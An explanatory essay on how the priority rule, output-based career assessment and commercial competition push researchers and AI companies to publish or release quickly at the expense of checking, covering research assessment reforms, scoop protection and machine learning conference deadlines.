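# The pressure to publish and release first in academia and AI

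## Why being first matters in research

Scientists have competed for several centuries to make their findings public first, because whoever does so gets the credit. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) similarly compete to release new models before their rivals. Both kinds of competition give people a reason to finish sooner, and they often do so by spending less time checking their work.

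The best-known early case is the quarrel between Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz over calculus, the mathematics of rates of change and areas under curves. Newton began developing his version in the mid-1660s and finished a treatise on it, the *Method of Fluxions*, in 1671. He never published the treatise, which came out in 1736, nine years after his death. Leibniz developed his version in the 1670s and published it in the journal *Acta Eruditorum* in October 1684. From 1699, Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of plagiarising Newton's unpublished ideas. A committee of the Royal Society in London ruled in Newton's favour in 1712, but Newton was the society's president and wrote much of the report himself. Historians now generally think the two men developed calculus independently.

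Newton was the first to work out calculus, but Leibniz was the first to publish it, which contributed to their dispute over credit. Scientists have since mostly favored publication, because outsiders can check a journal's date more easily than they can check when someone had an idea. The custom of crediting whoever makes a finding public first is called the *priority rule*. Applied strictly, it gives no credit to a team that was two weeks away from the same result. Researchers say that the faster team has *scooped* the slower one.

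### Merton's analysis

The American sociologist Robert Merton published the classic analysis of the rule in 1957, in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*. He had gathered a long list of priority disputes, reaching back to Galileo, and wanted to know why there were so many. Merton thought vanity was too weak an explanation, because some of the scientists involved were otherwise modest, and often a friend or a bystander with nothing to gain argued the claim more hotly than the discoverer did. Onlookers tend to get angry when they believe someone has broken a rule, so Merton tried to identify the rule at stake in these disputes.

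Merton argued that science, as an institution, expects its members to add something new to knowledge. Recognition from colleagues is the evidence that a scientist has done so, and whoever loses priority loses that evidence. Merton also described an opposing norm of modesty. Charles Darwin admitted in a letter of 1856 that he disliked the thought of writing for the sake of priority, but that it would annoy him if somebody else published his theory first. Merton also saw that the stress on originality could do harm, because some scientists will fake or steal results when originality is so highly rewarded and so hard to achieve.

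Merton granted that the stock of knowledge is the same size whoever gets the credit, but he held that repeatedly crediting the wrong people harms scientists and their institution. In *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (1996), the economists Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues found this account incomplete because Merton had not made clear how the institution would suffer. Their own explanation is based on how scientists are paid.

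### From a result to a career

Suppose a biologist works out the shape of a protein and publishes it before two competing laboratories do. Later papers on the protein cite hers, because custom obliges authors to name the source of a finding they build on, and databases count these citations. When she applies for a university post, the hiring committee looks at which journals accepted her papers, reads some of the papers, and often checks the citation counts. The post lets her apply for grants. Funders judge a proposal partly by what the applicant has already done, so the protein paper helps her again. The grant pays for instruments and students that help her produce the next result. Prizes tend to come late. Merton ranked prizes below eponymy, the naming of a discovery after its discoverer, as with Halley's comet.

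The economist Paul David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, adds positions of influence in professional bodies and public institutions to the list of rewards. People who write about this system often compare credit with money. *Race to the bottom*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), calls it "the currency of scientific careers", and Scientific American's *Intense Competition among Scientists Has Gotten out of Hand* uses nearly the same phrase. Credit does resemble money in that it accumulates. Each step in the biologist's career made the next one easier, so being scooped early can do more harm than the loss of one paper, although the measured loss from a single scoop is well short of total.

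Stephan and Levin (1996) list the love of solving puzzles and financial reward as motives for scientists, alongside the interest in priority. A scientist can enjoy solving a puzzle without telling anyone the answer, but Stephan and Levin credit the interest in priority with getting scientists to share information quickly.

### The case for rewarding speed

Economists have made the fullest case for the rule. *Toward a New Economics of Science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) set out the main arguments, and Barba Navaretti and colleagues restated them in 1996. An employer cannot observe how hard a researcher is working or verify their intentions, so a university that paid for effort would mostly get claims of effort. But specialists can examine a published result, so an employer can make payment depend on it. Barba Navaretti and colleagues say this is one reason why a scientist who fails at a very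 hard problem may get sympathy but no admiration.

Payment by results can also reward the runner-up, as when a tennis tournament pays the losing finalist. One reason for giving everything to the winner in science is that, once the winner has announced the result, a rival can copy it and claim to have been nearly there, and it is often impossible to tell how far behind the rival really was. Barba Navaretti and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, because word gets round about half-finished work and losing teams sometimes publish progress reports. David adds that a second paper reporting exactly what the first one did is worth much less, whereas a mine owner will pay about as much for the second ton of coal as for the first. David does allow the second paper some value, because repetition helps readers judge whether the finding is reliable.

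The priority rule also encourages scientists to share their findings. The Scientist's *Two Steps Toward Establishing Priority of Discovery* points out that a discovery kept private neither advances the scientist's reputation nor helps anyone else. Newton's method, for example, was of no use to mathematicians outside a small circle while his treatise was unpublished. Under the rule, scientists earn credit for a finding by making it public, an arrangement that Barba Navaretti and colleagues call "a remarkable social innovation".

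Once a finding is out, other specialists can test it, and people with other skills or better equipment can use it in ways its discoverer could not. David argues that openness speeds up this testing and saves teams from duplicating one another's work. On this view, a mistake in an early paper is tolerable because readers can find it and drop the claim, perhaps sooner than the original team would have found it by holding the paper back for another year. This is probably the strongest argument for speed, but it holds only if somebody does the testing.

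In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2003) asked how a society should divide its researchers among competing approaches to a problem. He showed that the priority rule divides them especially well when a second success adds little to the first.

Suppose, for example, that team A has an 80 per cent chance of solving a problem and that team B, using a different approach, has an independent 30 per cent chance. B's work determines whether the problem is solved only when A fails and B succeeds, which happens in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent of cases. If funders paid for every success, B would be paid in 30 per cent of cases, and its approach would attract too many people. Under the priority rule, B is paid only if it succeeds first. Both teams succeed in 24 per cent of cases, and if each is equally likely to be first in those, B is paid in 6 + 12 = 18 per cent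 of cases. The priority rule therefore distributes researchers between the approaches better than payment for every success would, but 18 per cent is still three times too high. In the extra 12 per cent of cases, A would have solved the problem anyway, and B's win only brings the answer forward, perhaps by only a few weeks. A gains from beating B in the same way, so both teams have a reason to hurry that is out of proportion to the benefit to anyone else.

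On its own, the rule would also put all the risk of research on the researcher, who might spend five years on a problem and come second. Loans would not solve this, since a lender cannot see whether the borrower is working hard either. Universities avoid the problem by paying researchers a salary for teaching and adding promotion and recognition. The economist Kenneth Arrow, quoted by Barba Navaretti and colleagues, called the pairing of teaching with research "something of a lucky accident".

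Even the rule's defenders saw defects in it. Dasgupta and David concluded that the norms of open science serve the long-run growth of knowledge well but cannot allocate research effort optimally. They also thought the mechanism was intricate, crude in places, and possibly more vulnerable to a fall in public funding than people suppose. The rule hastens the announcement of finished work but discourages scientists from sharing partial results, because they fear a rival will use them to reach the more important result first. Dasgupta and Eric Maskin showed in 1987 that competing teams also tend to choose projects that are too similar. This is in slight tension with Strevens's result, but the two may be compatible, because a rule can divide people sensibly among the available approaches and still leave too few approaches to choose from.

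On the question of haste, the more serious weakness in the case for early disclosure is that it relies on other people to catch errors, while a rule that rewards only the first finder gives little to anyone who repeats the work. The case also doesn't settle how good a result should be when it is disclosed. A team that waits can improve its paper but may lose the race. *Researchers' Dilemma*, by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, formally models how long researchers with a breakthrough let it mature before disclosing it. The time a team spends improving a project between starting it and making it public is its *maturation time*.

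### Three pressures, and the checking each one cuts into

Complaints about haste in research and AI tend to combine three pressures with different causes: races to be first, careers that depend on output, and competition between companies. One person can feel all three at once. Distinguishing them matters because each reduces a different kind of checking, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

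A race for priority needs a rival who is working on the same problem. The maturation time includes evaluation time, when the team checks its own work before anyone outside sees the paper. The team might repeat an experiment, look for a bug in the analysis code, or try to rule out a duller explanation of the result. A team that fears a rival can skip these checks without any outsider noticing. Many researchers now claim priority with a *preprint*, a paper they post publicly, for example on the server arXiv, before other specialists have reviewed it. This gives the finding a public date within days. Several journals, according to SIEPR, have also adopted *scoop protection*, a promise not to reject a paper because a rival published the same result shortly before.

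Scoop protection does not help a young researcher whose problem is a short list of publications. Where universities hire and promote on output, even a researcher with no rivals has a reason to finish one paper quickly and start the next. This pressure affects how carefully researchers work, and it also takes up reviewers' time. In *peer review*, an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists in the field, who look for errors and advise whether to publish it. Each additional paper needs reviewers, and the number of willing reviewers does not grow just because authors are writing more.

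In computer science, conference deadlines add to the pressure to publish quickly. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing behind most current AI, publish much of their work through conferences, which accept submissions only up to a fixed date. An author who misses the deadline must wait for the next suitable conference, often for months. Taking an extra week to check the work can therefore cause a long delay, even when nobody else is working on the problem.

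Competition between companies differs from the other two more than the word "race" suggests. *Frontier models* are AI models that are among the most capable when they are built, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use them to compete for customers, investors and staff. The priority rule applies poorly here because the second company to release a good model can still sell it. Being early may still be very valuable if customers settle on the first model that does what they need.

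The argument that outsiders will catch the errors is also weaker for commercial AI. Barba Navaretti and colleagues contrast open science with commercial technology, where a firm profits from a discovery by patenting it or keeping it secret and cares less whether rival teams have screened it. One of their examples is the transistor, which researchers at Bell Laboratories discovered in late December 1947. The first patent application followed in February 1948, and the laboratory kept the discovery secret for about seven months, until just before the inventors' paper appeared. A company that sells access to an AI model can also keep its methods secret. Users will find some of the faults after release, but by then they will already rely on the model, and the faults may also harm people who never chose to use it.

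Much of the checking therefore has to come earlier. *Pre-release evaluation* means testing a model's abilities, risks and safeguards before the company offers it to users. Testers may check, for instance, whether the model can help with a cyberattack or whether a cleverly worded request gets past its refusals. Some work for the company and some for outside organisations that depend on the company for access. The *testing window* for these testers is the time between their getting access to the model and its release. If the company has already set the release date, every delay in finishing the model shortens the window by the same amount.

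## Careers judged by output and early attempts to slow down, 1990s to 2022

Academic researchers seldom face a release date, but most need results by some deadline, such as the end of a contract, a grant renewal or a national assessment. They mostly present these results as a list of papers. Complaints about this are old, and Social Science Space's *Exploring the publish or perish mentality and its impact on research* (2024) credits the phrase "publish or perish" to the sociologist Logan Wilson, who used it in 1942. Many of the formal systems for judging researchers by output came later, and by the 1990s some governments had tied university budgets to these systems.

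### How committees came to count papers

Counting papers is partly an attempt to be fair. A hiring committee cannot read everything that fifty applicants have written, and its members may prefer people they know. A paper in a reviewed journal shows that someone outside the department has judged the work acceptable. *Journals Operating Predatory Practices Are Systematically Eroding the Science Ethos*, a 2025 article, gives a similar reason for the rule in many countries that doctoral students must publish before they graduate. Sometimes the rule requires at least three first-author papers, so a student with one outstanding paper must still publish two more, however ordinary, to graduate.

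Funders also look at past papers. In *Research funders need to embrace slow science* (2020), on the blog deevybee, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop points out that researchers usually have only a short time to build a record.

The United Kingdom introduced a national assessment of university research in 1986. Its current form, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), replaced the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) after 2008 and guides how around £2 billion a year is allocated. Panels of academics grade a selection of each department's work. Banal-Estañol et al. (2023) describe how such systems lead universities to press their staff to publish more and better papers, or to hire people who already do.

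The REF limits how many outputs a department can submit for each researcher. Up to 2014, departments normally submitted four for each researcher they entered. For the 2021 exercise, the requirement fell to an average of 2.5 per researcher, with between one and five from each person, according to Research Professional News' *Could revamped REF rules help researcher career development?*. A researcher's tenth paper therefore did not directly benefit the department, but everyone needed a few good ones published before the deadline.

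A short review period favours quick projects even when everyone involved would prefer good ones. Suppose a researcher on a three-year contract can choose between small projects that take a year each and one ambitious project. Each small project has an 80 per cent chance of yielding a paper, so three of them yield 2.4 papers on average, and the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or under 1 per cent. The ambitious project has a 30 per cent chance of working within three years and a 75 per cent chance of working within seven. If the university reviews the researcher after three years, a researcher who chose the ambitious project has a 70 per cent chance of having nothing to show. Most people would choose the small projects, even if the ambitious one were worth ten of them.

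Checking suffers for the same reason. If every small project needed four more months of checks, the researcher would finish two projects instead of three in three years. Haste can also spread without anyone deliberately choosing it. Clancy explains in *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?* that laboratories that put less effort into each project can finish more of them, gain prestige, and train more of the next generation in their methods.

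Researchers can also lengthen their publication lists by dividing one study into several papers, a practice known as salami slicing. *Evaluation by Citation* traces complaints about this practice to a 1981 commentary in *Science*, which reported that papers were getting shorter and author lists longer. The commentary used the term "least publishable unit" for a paper with just enough content to get published.

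Longer publication lists may reflect more co-authorship rather than more writing by each researcher. In *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, Fanelli and Larivière (2016) followed more than 40,000 researchers who published between 1900 and 2013. Recent researchers had put their names on more papers in their first fifteen years, but they also had more co-authors. When Fanelli and Larivière divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the increase disappeared. This is evidence against the claim that every scientist now produces more papers than their predecessors did. It is weaker evidence about how much time researchers spend checking their work, because a modern paper may need much more work than one from 1930.

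### Longer funding at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

If short reviews push researchers towards safe projects, researchers with longer and more forgiving funding ought to take more risks. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested this among American life scientists in *Incentives and Creativity*. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appoints biomedical researchers for five years at a time and leaves them free to change direction. Its first review is fairly lenient, and investigators who lose the appointment get two more years of declining support. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, lasts three to five years and funds a particular project, on which scientists need to show progress if they want the grant renewed.

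HHMI picks scientists who are already doing very well, so simply comparing its investigators with other scientists would mislead. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 investigators appointed in the 1993 to 1995 rounds with nearly 400 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the investigators. They measured how each group's output changed after the appointments, so that any fixed difference in talent between the groups would cancel out.

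Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total number of publications by 39 per cent, and the number among the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The investigators also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their least cited paper from before the appointment. Both increases would be expected if the investigators had started to take bigger risks, and Azoulay and colleagues also found signs that the investigators had moved into new topics.

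The comparison's main weakness is that weighting can match scientists only on their records, such as past publications. HHMI's reviewers may have noticed promise that no publication record shows, and may have appointed people just before their careers would have improved anyway. HHMI also provides generous money, expert feedback and prestige, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the longer time horizon. Because it measures citations rather than errors, it is better evidence about ambition than about checking. It is still useful evidence against the worry that researchers with fewer deadlines will produce less, at least for scientists as accomplished as these.

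### Publishing before the assessment deadline

The British assessments apply to far more people than HHMI does, and their deadlines let economists compare work published just before and just after. Groen-Xu, Teixeira and colleagues summarised their first analysis in 2018 in *Looming REF deadlines lead to a rush in publication*. It covered the outputs that universities submitted to the 2008 and 2014 exercises, which numbered 211,694 and 190,963 according to Times Higher Education's *REF cycles ‘force academics to rush out poorer quality research’* (2018).

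Work published by 31 December 2007 counted towards the first of these exercises, and later work towards the second. The submitted outputs included 35 per cent more from the year before that deadline than from the year after it. The surge was largest in slower fields such as history, and larger for books than for journal papers. By 2016 the papers from 2007 had 12 per cent fewer citations than those from 2008, despite being older. They had also appeared in journals with lower *impact factors*, which measure how often a journal's recent papers are cited on average.

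Steven Hill, then head of research policy at the Higher Education Funding Council for England, offered another explanation in Times Higher Education. Universities decided which 2007 papers to submit in 2007, when few people had had time to cite them. They chose among the 2008 papers in 2013, when they could see about five years of citations. If they tended to pick well-cited papers, the 2008 papers would look better even if researchers had done equally good work in both years. Hill also found little sign that total British output rose before deadlines. He accepted that the UK's share of world output fluctuated with the assessment cycle, but only in journals with low impact factors, which would also be expected if researchers were rushing out minor papers.

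Groen-Xu and colleagues replied that researchers know a journal's impact factor when they submit a paper, so hindsight cannot explain why the late papers appeared in weaker journals. This only partly answers the objection. Well-cited papers tend to appear in high-impact journals, so a university that picked its 2008 papers by their citations would also have picked papers from better journals.

The later analysis, *Short-term incentives of research evaluations* (Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues, 2023), is stronger because it covers 3,597,272 publications by UK researchers. That is far more than universities had ever submitted, which greatly weakens the selection problem. It again found that papers published just before deadlines had substantially fewer citations and appeared in journals with lower impact factors, and that both trends reversed abruptly afterwards. The pattern held around four deadlines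 from 1996 to 2014, according to *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows*, a summary from the lead author's university, Queen Mary University of London. Journals were also more likely to retract the papers from before a deadline, and the same researchers published at a steadier rate in years they spent outside the UK.

Two kinds of behaviour could produce this pattern. Researchers might submit a paper in November that they would otherwise have improved until spring. Or they might finish their minor papers before the deadline and keep the ambitious ones for afterwards, in which case each paper could get as much checking as it would have had anyway. The higher retraction rate suggests that early submission explains some of the pattern, but the timing data aren't enough to determine how much.

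Groen-Xu does not conclude that assessments should stop. She warns that researchers with too much time may slack off or cling to ambitious projects that have failed, and that the best interval between assessments varies by field. Her team mentions one university that acted on this, the London School of Economics, which lengthened the period before its main tenure review from five years to seven.

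### The evidence against a link with misconduct

Many people go further and blame pressure to publish for fraud. Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015), in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*, tested that belief by examining papers instead of asking scientists for their opinions. They collected 611 papers that journals had retracted in 2010 and 2011, mostly, they assumed, because of misconduct, along with 2,226 papers that had received a correction. They compared each one with the papers printed just before and after it in the same journal issue, which held constant the field, the date and the journal's retraction policy. They then looked at one author of each paper, choosing whoever had the most retractions and otherwise the first or last author.

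Researchers who published often and in prominent journals were less likely to have a retracted paper, the opposite of what would be expected if pressure caused misconduct. The risk of retraction was the same or lower in countries where publications affect a researcher's career, such as the United States and Germany, and in countries where they affect a university's funding, such as the UK. The risk was higher in countries that paid researchers cash for papers, though only in one of the two main versions of the analysis. Researchers with a shorter publishing history were also more likely to have a retracted paper.

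Fanelli and colleagues read this as contradicting the usual story, and they are probably right about deliberate fraud by prolific scientists. But a long publication list is a poor measure of the pressure somebody is under. A researcher with two papers and eight months left on a contract may worry much more about publishing than the head of a large, secure laboratory that produces twenty papers a year. Fanelli and colleagues looked for this by testing whether a researcher's publication record mattered more at some career stages than at others, and found no significant effect. They could not rule out that successful researchers work in institutions that take more care over integrity, and they acknowledged that their groups of countries overlapped too much to separate the effects of incentives from those of culture.

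The study is also weak evidence about haste, because journals retract very few papers, and rarely because an honest team skipped a control experiment. Corrections are more relevant, and highly cited researchers were more likely to correct their papers. Fanelli and colleagues treat a correction as a sign of integrity, since an author can usually leave a small mistake alone without penalty. But the higher correction rate could equally mean that these papers contained more small mistakes, or had more readers to find them.

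In a follow-up, *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct*, Fanelli, Costas and colleagues (2018) studied duplicated images instead of retractions. Specialists had inspected the images in 8,138 papers from the journal *PLOS ONE* and found problematic duplications in 346. In 83 of these the duplication was simple and probably accidental, but in the rest somebody had moved, rotated or altered an image, which is more suspicious. The main results again gave the pressure hypothesis little support beyond the link with cash payments. In a secondary analysis of richer countries, however, first authors who published more were more likely to have a suspicious image. Fanelli and colleagues said this might be the first direct support for the hypothesis or a fluke from running many tests.

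Survey evidence, by contrast, does link pressure to publish with questionable research practices, meaning conduct that falls short of outright fabrication. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* surveyed 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands, of whom 51.3 per cent admitted frequently engaging in at least one such practice. Higher publication pressure was associated with 1.22 times the odds of doing so, equivalent to the difference between a 50 per cent chance and one of about 55 per cent. The effect is modest, and people who feel under pressure may also be readier to admit to faults or to blame the pressure for them. Taken with the British data, the survey makes ordinary corner-cutting a more plausible result of pressure to publish than fraud.

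### Slow science

The first organised response was an appeal to researchers themselves. In a 2006 letter to *Nature*, the Australian biochemist Lisa Alleva proposed a "slow science" modelled on the slow food movement. In 2010 an anonymous group of researchers in Berlin, called the Slow Science Academy, published a one-page manifesto. Its central demand was that society give scientists time and that scientists take it, and it ended with the request "Bear with us, while we think." Scientific American's *The "Slow Science" Movement Must Be Crushed!*, which is mostly a joke, quotes its opening, in which the group said yes to fast modern science, including blogs and a constant flow of papers. The group wanted room for slower work alongside it.

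The same year, the French anthropologist Joël Candau wrote an appeal complaining that evaluators judged CVs by their length. More than 4,000 scientists signed it, according to University Affairs' *The Slow Science Movement*. Neither document included a way to bring about the change it called for, so a scientist who fully agreed still had to compete for jobs against people who had ignored it. The German magazine Laborjournal remarked that the academy had produced little beyond its manifesto.

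In *Fast Lane to Slow Science* (2019), Uta Frith, an emeritus professor at University College London known for her work on autism, suggested limiting how many papers anyone may publish in a year, and would have set the limit at one. She also suggested limiting the number of grants a researcher can hold at once. Frith had some 351 publications herself and admitted to regretting the weaker ones. She told Times Higher Education that the idea was "utopian", but hoped it would start a debate about the growing number of papers.

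Frith's proposed limit on papers would solve a problem that an appeal to slow down cannot, because nobody falls behind if everyone slows down. It would work badly in fields where large teams list dozens of authors on each paper, so Frith suggested listing fewer authors and describing everyone else's contribution in a postscript. No national funder or university system adopted her limit. Some conferences and preprint servers have since introduced submission limits, mainly to deal with the volume of papers.

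The usual objection to slow science is that it would hurt early-career researchers, who need publications to get their next post. Bishop disagreed, at least for the UK, arguing that the main British funders ask applicants for their best few papers instead of a complete list, which puts people who divide their work into many small papers at a disadvantage. A reader replied under her post that senior staff can tell their managers they are working on a few excellent papers for the REF, but doctoral students have about three years and will struggle to find a post with nothing published. Students therefore put out a few hasty papers, the reader wrote, and responsible supervisors encourage it.

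The commenter's argument is more convincing for anyone on a short contract. A funder's request for three excellent papers does not help a student who has had time to write only one. The request also fits poorly with Fanelli's finding that retractions are more common among researchers with short publishing histories, because the people who might benefit most from slowing down are the least able to do it alone.

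Slow science remains more an idea than a policy. Social Science Space's *The need for speed vs reliable science* (2025) repeats the case for it. *Toward Reliable and Reproducible Research in Organic Photocatalysis by Carbon Nitride* (2025) describes the slow science manifesto sympathetically but states that it "does not fit well in modern research practices".

### Changing what committees look at

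Other reformers tried to change how evaluators judge researchers. In December 2012 a group of editors and publishers met at a cell biology conference in San Francisco and drafted the Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which they published in 2013. DORA mainly recommends that nobody use journal-based measures such as the impact factor to judge an individual paper or scientist, or to decide on hiring, promotion or funding. A few heavily cited papers can account for much of a journal's citation average, so the average is a poor guide to any one paper in it. DORA also recommends that institutions tell applicants, especially early-career ones, exactly how they will be judged.

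Signing DORA is voluntary, and no one enforces it. By 2025 more than 25,000 individuals and organisations had signed, but a signature is weak evidence that the signatory changed how they judge researchers. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure evaluations* (McKiernan et al., 2019) examined promotion documents from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. Among the research-intensive universities, 40 per cent mentioned the impact factor or something close to it. Most of the universities that mentioned it supported its use, and none prohibited it. Most of the documents dated from DORA's early years, so they are better evidence of the practices it was trying to change than of its effects.

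The Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment, published in July 2022, commits its signatories to more. They agree to rely mainly on expert judgement, with numbers in a supporting role, and to abandon inappropriate uses of the impact factor and similar measures. They also agree to avoid using university rankings to assess researchers, which matters because research makes up 60 per cent of the score in Times Higher Education's ranking, for example. Signatories join the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), are expected to publish an action plan, and have five years to review and revise their criteria at least once. Membership passed 700 organisations, most of them in Europe. The first signatories' five years end in 2027, so it is too early to say whether the agreement has changed who gets hired. *Lost in a Sea of Information*, a 2026 article on the flood of papers about microplastics,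 calls the coalition an encouraging sign but also says that funders favour short-term results.

The strongest argument against both agreements is that committees began counting because reading papers takes time and expert judgement can favour friends and famous laboratories. When Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would drop the impact factor from hiring and promotion, about 170 Dutch academics signed an open letter warning that assessment would become more arbitrary and that young researchers would suffer when they applied abroad. The second concern is hard to dismiss, because a postdoctoral researcher in Utrecht may have to apply next year to a university that still uses such metrics.

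A simpler reform keeps the same committees but limits how many publications they see. From July 2010 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's largest research funder, limited applicants to five publications in their CVs, plus two for each year of funding they requested. Since 2023 its standard CV has allowed up to ten publications and ten other published results, such as data sets or software. An eleventh paper therefore adds nothing to the application, and a careful paper among the ten may add more than a hasty one.

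Reviewers can still look up the full list in a few seconds. A short list may also shift competition from the number of papers to the prestige of the journals. A physicist who commented on Bishop's post argued that committees often judge quality by the name of the journal, so that one paper in *Nature* or *Science* counts for far more than one in a respected specialist journal. On that view, young researchers who cannot get into the famous journals compensate by writing more papers. A limit removes that option and may make them compete harder for the journals where novelty matters most and being scooped does the most harm. There seems to be no good study of whether limits on listed papers have led anyone to publish less or check their work more.

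### Accepting papers before the results

With a *registered report*, a journal decides whether to accept a study before the researchers collect the data. The researchers submit their question, method and planned analysis, and reviewers criticise the plan. If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the finished paper whatever the results. The team then does the study and submits the full paper. The reviewers check that the team followed the plan and drew sensible conclusions, but the journal cannot reject the paper for having a dull result. The neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, including *Nature* since 2023.

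Reviewers who see the plan before the data are collected can help fix a bad experiment instead of only criticizing it afterward. A team that has been promised publication also has less reason to rush the analysis or search for a striking result, since neither will affect whether the paper appears.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. Psychologists are unlikely to be right 96 per cent of the time, so many failures must be missing from the ordinary literature or disguised in it. Part of the gap may come from the kind of study people choose to register, since many of the registered reports were attempts to repeat earlier work. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) assessed quality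 more directly by asking 353 researchers to review papers of both kinds. The registered reports did better on average on all 19 criteria, including the rigour of the methods. Neither study can rule out that scientists who choose the format are more careful to begin with.

Review of a registered report's plan can take months, and the team cannot start collecting data while it waits. This delay is especially hard on researchers with short contracts. Peer Community In Registered Reports, a free reviewing service that opened in 2021, reduces the wait by letting authors book reviewers in advance with a short outline. The format suits experiments with a clear hypothesis much better than exploratory work, because a scientist with a new data set often doesn't know the question in advance. Registered reports are accordingly most common in psychology and neuroscience, though even there they are still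 a small minority of papers.

### Protecting the team that comes second

A registered report helps a team that has not started collecting data. Several journals also offer scoop protection, which helps a team that has nearly finished when a rival publishes. The biomedical journal *eLife* was an early example. In *Beyond scoops to best practices*, the neuroscientist Eve Marder (2017) wrote that many scientists know of colleagues who had rushed out a study without all the necessary controls because they feared being scooped. She said the journal's editors had always tried to judge a paper on its merits and not to penalise it if a rival published first while they were considering it. She encouraged authors to post a preprint when they submitted a paper, and noted that some competing laboratories had begun to submit their papers together.

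Since 2023, *eLife* has published every paper it sends out for review, together with the reviewers' assessment. A rival's paper therefore cannot lead to rejection once a paper is sent out, though editors still choose which papers to send.

The journals of PLOS, a non-profit publisher, have more exact terms. At first, most of them protected a team only from the day it submitted its manuscript. *PLOS ONE* didn't need this protection because it never considered novelty. In January 2018, the editors of *PLOS Biology* announced in *The importance of being second* that a scooped team would have six months from the rival's publication or preprint to submit its own paper. PLOS's *Complementary Research* policy now applies the same terms to primary research across its journals. Editors disregard closely related work that appears after submission or in the six months before it.

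Which teams benefit from protection against being scooped depends on when it begins. *Nature Communications* promised in *Strength in numbers* (2020) to disregard competing papers that appear while a manuscript is under review or revision. *Molecular Oncology* has a similar rule, according to *Creating a smoother path to scientific publication* (2026). A team that is still repeating its key experiment when a rival publishes gets no protection from these rules, so it has a reason to submit early and do the checks during review. A rule that also covers rival papers published up to six months before submission lets the team finish the checks first.

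The biologist Jacob Corn led one of the first teams to use the *PLOS Biology* policy, after losing a race to a group under Jin-Soo Kim. In *Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped*, Kim described how pleased he was that the journal had accepted Corn's paper. PLOS also reported that its editors found that the scooped studies they reviewed were thorough and of high quality. PLOS's report covers only a small number of its own papers, and it doesn't show that any team took longer over its work because of the protection. In computer simulations by Leonid Tiokhin and colleagues, which Biocompare reported, scoop protection reduced the temptation to rush but was not enough by itself to make research reliable.

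Scoop protection also lets a latecomer copy a published result and claim to have been nearly finished, a problem that economists cite to justify the priority rule. Six months is probably too short to complete most biology projects from scratch, but a team with the right equipment might manage it in a fast field. A longer period would give honest teams more time to check their work, but it would also make copying easier.

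A more basic limit of scoop protection is that a journal can promise only to publish the second paper. It cannot make a hiring committee value that paper as much as the first, and a team hoping to publish in a famous journal without such a policy still has good reason to hurry. In 2026 individual journals and publishers still decide whether to offer scoop protection, so a cautious team has to check before it submits which ones offer it and from what date.

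## Preprints and conference deadlines in machine learning, 2012 to 2025

Journals promise scoop protection, but machine learning researchers publish in them much less than biologists do. Their most prestigious outlets are three annual conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In most sciences a conference talk previews a later journal article, but in machine learning the conference paper is usually the final version, and hiring committees count it as a full publication.

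Computer scientists favored conferences because they were quick. A journal might hold a paper for two years, but a conference has to decide before it meets. Preprints are quicker still. Machine learning grew fast after 2012, when a neural network built at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers increasingly posted their papers on arXiv, which physicists had used since 1991, and the first ICLR, in 2013, asked authors to post their submissions there. Preprints show only when a team had a result, so the field kept its conferences, where acceptance shows that somebody else thought the result was good.

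### From deadline to decision

The NeurIPS review process leaves little time for checking papers. In 2025, authors had to register a title and abstract by 11 May and submit the full paper by 15 May. Reviewing ran from 29 May to 2 July, just under five weeks, so a reviewer with five papers had about a week for each, alongside an ordinary job. Authors could reply to their reviews from 24 to 30 July, and discussion continued for another week, until 6 August. Decisions came on 18 September, eighteen weeks after the submission deadline. The conference opened in San Diego on 2 December, about six and a half months after the deadline. The 2026 timetable was similar, with papers due on 6 May and reviews out on 22 July.

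Reviewers do not always use the five weeks well. In *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, conference chairs Koniusz, Chen and colleagues wrote that many authors had received late or poor reviews. The chairs piloted new measures to address this.

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* barred authors from submitting a revised version during the reply week, so that nobody would have to revise in a rush. If a reviewer notices a missing experiment, the committee must either trust the authors to add it later or reject the paper. A journal editor could give the authors three months to run the experiment and then reconsider the paper.

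The same call offers some protection against being scooped. Reviewers would generally not reject a submission because of a similar paper that appeared online after 1 March, about eleven weeks before the deadline. This window is less than half the six months that PLOS allows. Authors still had to cite the rival paper and, where feasible, compare their results with it.

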